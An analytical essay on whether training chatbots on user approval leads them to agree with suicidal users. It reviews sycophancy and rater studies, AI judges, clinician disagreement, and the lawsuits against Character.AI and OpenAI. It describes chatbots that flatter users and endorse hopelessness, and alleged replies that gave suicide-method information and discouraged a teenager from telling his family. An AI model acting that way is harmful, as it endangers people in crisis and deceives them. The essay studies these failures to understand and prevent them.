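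Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested more gradual differences by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy first while remaining respectful, a default version had no special instructions, one version was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. Two hundred participants each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

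Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with the default (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less. In separate tests, users pressed each version to change its answers to factual questions. The objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the default with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%.

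However, neither sycophantic version earned significantly higher ratings than the default. The default already agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80% of the time, so participants may have been getting as much agreement as they wanted. If approval levels off like this in a crisis, a warm reply that disagreed on one point might be rated almost as highly as one that agreed on everything. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed, a distinction that is crucial for the engaged safe reply.

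Neither team studied suicidal people, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts. Evidence from real use covers more serious conversations but can't establish cause. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs, while about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

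In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, their term for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion. These categories include people who let a chatbot write their romantic messages, so the higher approval rate may not apply to crisis conversations. The researchers also note that some people may want to defer to the chatbot.

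Developers can adjust a model to users' tastes without including thumbs-up data in a reward. Anthropic tested whether its late-2025 models could correct course when continuing older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributed Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, which its testing had found could feel excessive to users. It had reduced this tendency in Opus and thought this probably explained the lower score. Opus did very well on Anthropic's other sycophancy tests, so the weakness may have been confined to conversations that had already gone wrong.

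### How strongly preference data favours agreement

If approval explains unsafe replies, developers' training data should favour agreement where agreement is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked this in three public datasets. An AI grader scored how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

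Preferred replies were only slightly more agreeable than rejected ones. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where paid workers judged replies as if they had written the requests, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

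This counts against the idea that raters generally reward flattery, but two details are less reassuring. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People judging replies to their own questions may favour agreement more when the subject is serious, as the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues would predict, but the datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence. The preference for agreement was also stronger when users seemed closed to disagreement, as someone who feels certain that life will not improve might be.

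One category, unsupported claims about oneself, resembles statements like "I've been a burden on everyone." In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims by 7.7 points. The other two datasets had too few examples to measure this preference. The Community Alignment result suggests that some raters will favor a reply that rejects a user's unfounded self-criticism, although nothing indicates that these raters were in crisis themselves.

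Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. When two replies in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If we use 59% instead of the invented 70%, training at β = 0.2 would raise the probability of the endorsing reply from 5% to about 24%. This is only an illustration, since much of the agreement in the dataset was appropriate.

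Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the models. For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. The team then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a simple way of optimising for reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference.

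### Other explanations for unsafe replies

An unsafe reply can have causes other than approval training. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, uses text that includes forums where people agree that life is hopeless, so a model could learn to endorse despair without any ratings. The model might also be playing a character or following the tone of a long conversation.

Pretraining on such text is part of any explanation, because it helps determine the starting share that later training multiplies. But it cannot by itself explain why behaviour changes after preference training. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model gave safe answers until the simulated feedback began. Shapira and colleagues found that a model became more sycophantic after further training on a reward. Pretraining also poorly explains the GPT-4o episode. Sycophancy increased with one update,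 and OpenAI responded by restoring the previous version, though the update's fresher data may have contributed to the increase.

Role-play is a serious alternative explanation for unsafe replies, since instructions alone can change a chatbot drastically. Naveed and Fain produced both their most accurate and their least accurate versions from the same trained model by changing only the system prompt. If a chatbot endorses hopelessness while playing a devoted partner or a despairing friend, the character's instructions may be enough to explain the reply. Approval could still have influenced which characters a company offers and users choose, but that would be a commercial decision rather than an effect of the reward model.

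Conversation length also matters. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of test scenarios with several exchanges. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 98.6% and 86%. The scenarios also included more ambiguous cases, so length may not account for the whole difference. In another test, models had to continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, some of which older versions of Claude had handled badly. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and Opus 4.5 91%. Anthropic explains that a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

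A long conversation does not by itself seem to make a chatbot more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a long series of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions before a user's claim, inappropriate agreement across 14 models fell by 1.45 percentage points. A long conversation with personal content raised it by about two points. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the claim, raised it by 7 points on average, from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse. Stored information about a person's despair may therefore matter more than the length of the conversation.

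Approval training might make the first endorsing reply more likely, and the model's tendency to stay consistent might then make later ones even more likely. Anthropic also uses human preference data, along with material based on its own views of Claude's character, to train replies about suicide and self-harm. Its newer models still improved in long conversations, so training on people's preferences does not inevitably make a chatbot handle such conversations worse.

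A model can also learn to agree too readily without any approval signals from users. Developers often have an AI judge score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. They then trained a small model on 20 such sets of criteria, and on 20 more that favoured the opposite qualities. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 after ten steps. For supportiveness alone, the gap reached 6 points. They had picked qualities likely to produce this result, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions. Still, a developer who replaced thumbs-up data with an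 AI judge that rewards support could end up with the same problem.

Transcripts of unsafe conversations are not enough to tell these causes apart, because each could produce the same words. A company could test them by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether user approval counts towards the reward, then giving both the same simulated crisis conversations. Some would be short and others long, and only some would ask the model to play a character. If approval training were responsible, the copy trained on approval would endorse hopelessness more often than the other, even in its first reply and when not playing a character. If long conversations were the main cause, both copies would start out safe and become less safe at a similar rate.

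## Whether raters notice when a comforting reply is unsafe

In the invented example, paid raters supplied 40% of the comparisons and offset the preference of users in crisis, but only because they usually noticed something wrong with the endorsing reply and rejected it. Developers could have lay raters, other AI models or clinicians compare the replies.

### Lay raters

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether ordinary readers can tell comfort from agreement. They sorted the behaviours in a supportive reply into three groups:

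- Soothing means acknowledging feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth.
- Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining a common reaction, or gently questioning the person's view of who is at fault.
- Endorsement means agreeing with that view, treating the person's guesses as facts, or raising the emotional temperature. Guesses include how things will turn out, so a reply that told the woman her life would not improve would count.

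The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges from other companies both scored 8,930 of the replies.

The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist did the opposite. The share of replies that presented unproven interpretations as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist. Endorsement and soothing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so readers could not tell from a warm tone whether a reply also endorsed the user's view.

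Chi and colleagues then recruited 94 American adults online. Each participant read one post and its three replies, marked which behaviours each reply contained, and rated how helpful it was. About three people judged each reply. Two raters with clinical training independently coded 60 of the 90 replies. In the table, an agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly what chance would produce.

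| Measure | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of each AI judge with the experts' average | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 0.63 and 0.65 |
| Agreement among lay raters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Instances marked by both experts that lay majorities caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Instances both experts ruled out that lay majorities also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |

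A majority of lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The questionnaire asked about endorsement directly, so raters who simply pick the better of two replies might notice it even less often.

False alarms are also a problem if a chatbot rarely endorses hopelessness. Suppose lay raters checked 100 replies, five of which endorsed hopelessness. At these rates, they would catch three of the five and wrongly flag about 13 of the other 95.

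The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A preplanned test confirmed that the difference was smaller than half a point, though the raters could still have had a slight preference. They did not penalise endorsement or clearly reward it. Suppose raters like these picked the endorsing reply half the time, and users in crisis picked it 70% of the time. Adding the raters' choices to the users' would weaken the overall preference for the endorsing reply but could not reverse it, however many raters the company hired.

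The study has important limits because the posts described general distress and the raters were judging strangers' problems. Someone in distress might be more drawn to agreement than these raters were, but would also know better whether an interpretation was true. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone really has treated the user unfairly. The 12 instances that lay raters missed were therefore not necessarily unsafe.

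### AI models as judges

Trainers have long used the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2) to test human helpers. It contains 24 remarks by a depressed or suicidal patient, each followed by two possible replies. In one item, the patient doubts that anyone cares whether they live or die. In one reply, the helper tells the patient how isolated they sound, and in the other, the helper asks why they think nobody cares.

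The test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score adds up how far these ratings are from those of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better. In earlier studies, experienced volunteers on a Belgian crisis line scored 47.5, and American counsellors with master's degrees scored 54.7 before training in suicide intervention and 41.0 after.

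*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) gave the test to three models in mid-2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ChatGPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5. All three rated replies higher than the experts did, by 0.61 to 0.87 points on average, but ranked them in a similar order to the experts, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.96.

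Companies have since replaced these models, but the combination of generous ratings and good ordering is still instructive. The preference formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a judge that added the same bonus to every reply would not change the result.

A later test suggests that the bonus varies from reply to reply. *Benchmarking Language Models for Clinical Safety*, a primer with companion code called *mental health benchmark tutorial*, reports SIRI-2 results for nine models from three companies. All nine overrated inappropriate replies that sounded supportive. This would narrow the rating gap between comforting unsafe replies and safe ones, where a wide gap matters most for a reward model.

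The nine models' SIRI-2 scores ranged from 19.5 to 84.0. Changing the instructions alone could shift a model's score by as much as the difference between trained and untrained people. The best model came close to the lowest score the test allows, so the test may no longer distinguish between the strongest judges.

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mental health conversations that people had rated for seven qualities, including safety and empathy. The trained model, TheraJudge, agreed closely with human ratings of safety, scoring 0.879 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-7B without this training scored 0.145, and the best of several commercial models scored 0.685.

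The improvement is large, but the estimate is imprecise (interval 0.561 to 0.958). The researchers calculated it across only nine chatbots, so it mainly shows that TheraJudge ranks chatbots much as people do. A judge could rank chatbots well and still miss a dangerous reply. The conversations covered counselling in general, and the commercial models were from 2025 or earlier.

Rahman and colleagues also used TheraJudge to guide automatic revisions, and report that these repaired every reply with a poor safety rating. However, their figures are inconsistent. They give an average safety rating of 4.95 out of 5 before revision, but also say that 10.1% of the replies scored 3 or lower, which would make the average at most 4.8.

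The best evidence on suicide itself comes from VERA-MH, an open-source test of chatbot safety. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used 90 conversations between one AI model playing a user and another playing the chatbot. Clinicians and AI judges used the same form to rate whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user towards human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. Validating a user in a way that could reinforce harm gets the worst rating, "high potential for harm".

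Four AI judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.77 to 0.82, about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77). But the judges missed 15 to 23% of the ratings of high potential for harm.

The test helped detect omissions. One judge said that in half of the conversations, the chatbot never properly established whether the user was suicidal or in danger. A user who found the chatbot kind might not notice that it had failed to ask.

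Bentley and her colleagues work at Spring Health, a mental health company that publishes the VERA-MH code, so an outside replication would be valuable. The clinicians found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic. These users often revealed more or less about their suicidal thoughts than instructed, which makes it harder to tell how well the test covers people who only hint at them.

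### What clinicians prefer

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians, who know the guidance, prefer safe replies. It used a platform where clinicians compare two AI answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also score each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, so the researchers could compare each vote with the same person's safety scores.

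In 46% of the 5,168 comparisons analysed, clinicians chose an answer they had scored no higher on harmlessness than the one they rejected. The figure was 39% for accuracy, and between 39% and 46% for clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

Most of these cases were ties. On any single criterion, clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower only 2 to 4% of the time. They rarely voted against their own safety judgement, but they often voted on other grounds. Choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is sensible. It becomes a problem when a developer trains a reward model on the votes alone, because the votes don't record whether clinicians chose an answer for its safety.

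Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than harmlessness and accuracy did. These categories overlap, since an incomplete answer may be unsafe because it leaves out a warning. But preferred answers tended to be longer, and about half of the longer answers had failing scores for harmlessness, compared with 23% of the shorter ones. Harder questions may have led to both longer answers and more failures.

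Very few of the questions were about psychiatry, so the 46% figure cannot be applied to crisis conversations. It does show that hiring experts is not enough if a company records only which reply they liked.

### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians can also disagree about what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models to invented messages about mental health. They used five-point scales for eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples.

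The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or error. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for severity of harm. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor agreement.

Replies about suicide were among the most disputed. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.598 points, second only to replies about hallucinations, at 0.602. The average for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was 0.461.

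These deviations are small, so the psychiatrists may have been closer to one another than a figure like 0.186 suggests. If most replies are of similar quality, even half-point differences between raters can produce a low correlation.

However, the psychiatrists disagreed substantially about boundaries. One, whose ratings averaged 2.13, gave 92% of the replies a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another, whose ratings averaged 3.82, was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

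In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the reply would get the user to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a rater cannot see. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. They doubt that more training would help, since it might only pressure experts to conform.

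The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues agreed far better, at 0.77. This may be partly because their form asked about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear question about suicidal thoughts or safety. The psychiatrists had to rate qualities such as empathy on a scale, which leaves more room for personal standards.

The two results are not directly comparable, though. They use different statistics, and the VERA-MH conversations ranged from users at no risk to users in immediate danger, which makes some judgements easy. The six clinicians also worked for the same company and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Even then, when two of them disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

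### Scoring behaviours instead of choosing a reply

If raters choose a reply for its warmth, and that reply also agrees with the user that nothing will improve, the reward model may learn to favour both. A form that lists behaviours lets raters record each one separately, so the developer can reward the warmth and penalise the agreement.

This method also gives each group of raters work that suits it. Lay raters can say whether a reply is clear and comforting, and users can say whether they felt understood. Clinicians can define the behaviours and decide disputed cases. AI judges can apply the definitions to far more conversations than clinicians could read, as long as clinicians regularly check a sample. The sample should include warm replies that the judge has passed, because the models tested on SIRI-2 overrated replies of this kind.

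People without clinical expertise may be better at spotting unsafe replies if clinicians write the questions they answer. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), such raters reached substantial agreement with one another on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. But the study did not compare their ratings with clinicians' ratings of the same replies, so their agreement does not show that the ratings were correct.

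Raters still need judgement when they work from a list of behaviours. The two experts in the study by Chi and colleagues used written definitions and examples, but their agreement on endorsement was only 0.40. It is easy to check whether a reply asks about suicide, but deciding whether it endorses a belief means judging how certain the reply sounds and whether the facts support it. Narrower questions might help, such as whether the reply states that the user's situation will never improve.

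When developers combine separate scores, high scores on other measures can also outweigh a low safety score. Rahman and colleagues define a reward as a weighted sum of their seven ratings, with a weight of 0.25 for empathy, 0.20 for safety and 0.55 for the other five together. Suppose an endorsing reply scores 2 out of 5 for safety and 5 for everything else. Its total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4. A plainer reply that scores 5 for safety and 4 for everything else gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, so the unsafe reply receives the higher reward.

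VERA-MH rates each of its five areas by the worst behaviour in that area, so a reply that reinforced suicidal thinking would be rated as having high potential for harm, even if the rest of it was kind.

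## What the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI allege about training

Researchers have mostly studied unsafe replies using simulated users or strangers' posts. Families who sue chatbot companies have the conversations of real people, some of whom died by suicide. But their lawyers choose which excerpts go into the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and the plaintiffs still have to prove its allegations.

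The families blame how the companies designed their chatbots, which can mean several things. A company may train a model on user approval until it agrees too readily. It may add features that keep people talking, such as memory or a human-like manner, without using approval in training. Or it may have a sound rule against encouraging self-harm but fail to enforce it. A single conversation could fit any of these explanations, and evidence for one does not establish another.

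### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, including fictional people, celebrities and characters that users invent. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot they worked on, citing its safety and fairness policies. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

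Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the character shortly before he died.

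Garcia alleges that the company made its characters seem human. They hesitated, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real people. Some claimed to be licensed therapists. The app did not verify ages, offered no way to report problems, and did not let users exclude indecent content. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory, which she said captures psychiatric profiles of children.

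Her main allegation about training is that the company used Sewell's conversations to hold his attention and so obtain more data for its language models. The order does not describe the training in enough detail to tell whether the company trained its models to produce more of whatever kept people chatting, which would have made retention an approval signal.

Role-play could also explain much of the alleged behaviour. In the last exchange, the character answered as a romantic partner and did not recognise that Sewell was in danger. If the role explains this reply, the chatbot lacked a safeguard to interrupt role-play when a user may be at risk.

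### The 2025 ruling on speech and product liability

Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds. According to AEI, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims that allegedly harmful speech led a minor to suicide. It also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote.

In May 2025 Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the characters' output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its characters to video game characters but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

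Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett had asked whether the First Amendment would apply differently to an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like, or to an AI tool that decides which posts are hateful. It is unclear in either case whether a person has chosen a message. Approval training raises a similar question, because it also favours whatever people are likely to prefer. Conway's ruling does not discuss reward models, so it is uncertain how much the similarity would matter in court.

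The company also argued that product liability law did not apply because its app was a service. Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Under this distinction, a claim about the lack of age checks concerns a defect in the app, while a character's remarks about suicide look more like expression. An endorsing reply is harder to classify because its words are content, but a decision to reward a model for pleasing users is a design choice.

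Most of the claims survived, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged that the defendants created a foreseeable risk they could control. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

FIRE, an American free speech group, criticises the court's First Amendment analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app's design contributed to Sewell's death. The ruling does not bind judges in other cases, though they may find it persuasive.

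### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. *Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) gives the family's first account of events.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about anxiety, loneliness and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. In December he mentioned that the thought of suicide calmed him, and his family alleges that ChatGPT's reply normalised this. From January it allegedly gave him information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources, and continued to do so after he showed it evidence of a suicide attempt. It also allegedly told him that it knew him better than his brother did, and discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger.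 According to the family, it eventually agreed with his reasons for wanting to die.

If the account is accurate, ChatGPT broke the rules against giving method information and endorsing hopelessness. Training that rewards agreement could help explain the endorsement. It could also make a model less likely to refuse questions about methods, but OpenAI's filters should have blocked those answers anyway.

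The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages and images for signs of danger, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, with more than 90% confidence for 23 of them. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but the system never ended a conversation. It also allegedly gave a dangerous image on his last day a self-harm score of 0%. These would be failures to detect danger and to act on it, and both could have happened without approval training.

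The complaint also contrasts the 213 times Adam mentioned suicide with the 1,275 times ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's count is a poor measure of how much it encouraged suicide, because the count might include replies that asked about suicidal thoughts or named a suicide hotline.

The family also alleges that OpenAI brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. They rely on press reports and statements by former employees. They also cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions in tests with a single prompt, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The gap supports the claim that single-prompt tests overstated how safe the model was in ordinary use, although the second test may also have been harder in other ways.

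### The claims about engagement and approval

The Raines allege that OpenAI intended several features of GPT-4o to make users dependent and lengthen their sessions. The model wrote as though it had feelings, flattered users and invited them to keep talking. It also had a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default. They also allege that Adam's use rose from less than an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March.

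The *First Amended Complaint* gives two figures for Adam's heaviest use, more than 650 messages a day and more than 300. They may be compatible, because the larger figure includes messages in both directions and the smaller includes only those Adam sent. Either figure would suggest a strong attachment, but would not show which feature produced it or whether OpenAI had set out to lengthen his sessions.

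Adam's family quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence that the model was trained to win users' approval. But OpenAI was explaining an update from late April 2025, and Adam died on 11 April, so that update's reward for thumbs-up ratings cannot have affected his conversations.

Earlier versions of GPT-4o may still have been too agreeable. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said GPT-5 had made significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance. The Decoder quotes an OpenAI developer who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". These remarks support the claim that the model had a problem, but they do not identify approval training as the cause.

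eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to end conversations about suicide, because users find that jarring. The model was meant to keep talking while directing the person to resources such as helplines. So users' reactions apparently influenced how ChatGPT handled suicide. But a company can consider such reactions when it writes a rule without using ratings as a reward, and suicide prevention specialists also warn against abruptly cutting people off.

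The amended complaint also alleges, "on information and belief", that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024. This legal phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but do not know it first-hand. Internal records could provide much better evidence about training, especially records showing which rewards OpenAI used for the versions of ChatGPT Adam talked to, how much weight each reward had, and whether anyone measured the effect on conversations about suicide.

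### The changes to OpenAI's self-harm rules

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm to increase engagement. *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the family's lawyers, says this changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. According to TIME, the lawyers must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

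This claim has the best public documentation because OpenAI published the rules. The quotations in the amended complaint and the lawyers' summary let readers compare the rules' wording with the family's reading of it.

| Date | What the rules asked | What the family alleges | What complicates the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide | The rule is about requested content and does not mention users who disclose suicidal thoughts |
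| May 2024 | Help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation | OpenAI replaced refusal with engagement | The rules also prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm |
| February 2025 | Respond with empathy, avoid unrealistic reassurance, never quit the conversation, and take extra care in risky situations | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and merely urged caution | The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm remained |

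The lawyers' summary says the February revision downgraded the ban on encouragement. The amended complaint, however, acknowledges that the ban remained, but argues that it was ineffective because OpenAI had told the model to keep talking and its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

OpenAI moved away from refusal, but much of the new wording resembles advice from suicide prevention organisations, including the instructions to acknowledge feelings, avoid judgement and guide people towards help. However, the passages that the family quotes contain no instructions to ask directly about suicide or to avoid agreeing that nothing will improve, both of which are important parts of a safe reply that engages with the user.

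The family also alleges that the rules told ChatGPT to assume the best about users' intentions and forbade it to ask about them. Such a ban would conflict with the advice to ask directly about suicide. But the May 2024 rules told the model to ask clarifying questions when necessary, so the conflict may have been smaller than the family claims.

The Raines describe the February rules as a formula of acknowledging emotion, reassuring the user and continuing the conversation, and they argue that ChatGPT's harmful replies followed it. But a safe reply could also do all three. If the family has quoted them accurately, the replies were dangerous because they supported Adam's reasons for dying, which the written rules prohibited. Training might have rewarded agreement more strongly than following the rules, or the model might have followed them less closely as the conversation grew longer. The published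 rules don't show which explanation is correct.

The wording also does not show OpenAI's motive. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that the company made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI attributed the February revision to customisability, transparency and intellectual freedom, and said guardrails against real harm would remain.

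The lawyers cite Adam's chats after February as further evidence. According to their summary, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, 17% of which did. But his condition was also deteriorating, and one person's history is not enough to separate the effect of the new rules from that of a worsening crisis. OpenAI may also have trained the model on the rules before or after the day it published them. Comparing many users' conversations before and after a known change to the model would be much more informative.

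### The dispute over causation

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI says he told the chatbot that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. It also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

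OpenAI names other influences. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI also says he had looked for information about suicide elsewhere, PC Gamer reports.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they do not rule out that it made his condition worse. The family alleges that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in his death, which under California law need not be the only cause. The complaint's wording is less careful where it describes his death as the "inevitable result" of OpenAI's priorities. His history can also support the family's case, since safeguards exist largely for people who have had suicidal thoughts.

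Both parties' accounts of the warnings may be true. The family acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, but alleges that it also gave harmful information. A count of more than 100 referrals does not show whether they came at the most dangerous moments, or whether the same replies also contained something unsafe.

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, which require users to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family responds that Adam's use was reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI's own rules support them, because in those rules OpenAI told the model how to talk to people in distress and not to leave the conversation. *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also accuses Adam of getting around its safety features. If he did, that might reduce the company's responsibility, or it might show that the safeguards were too weak for a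 product teenagers use.

OpenAI also cites Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in its defence, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. This federal law generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It is disputed whether the law covers a chatbot's replies, since the company's own model writes them, unlike posts on a forum.

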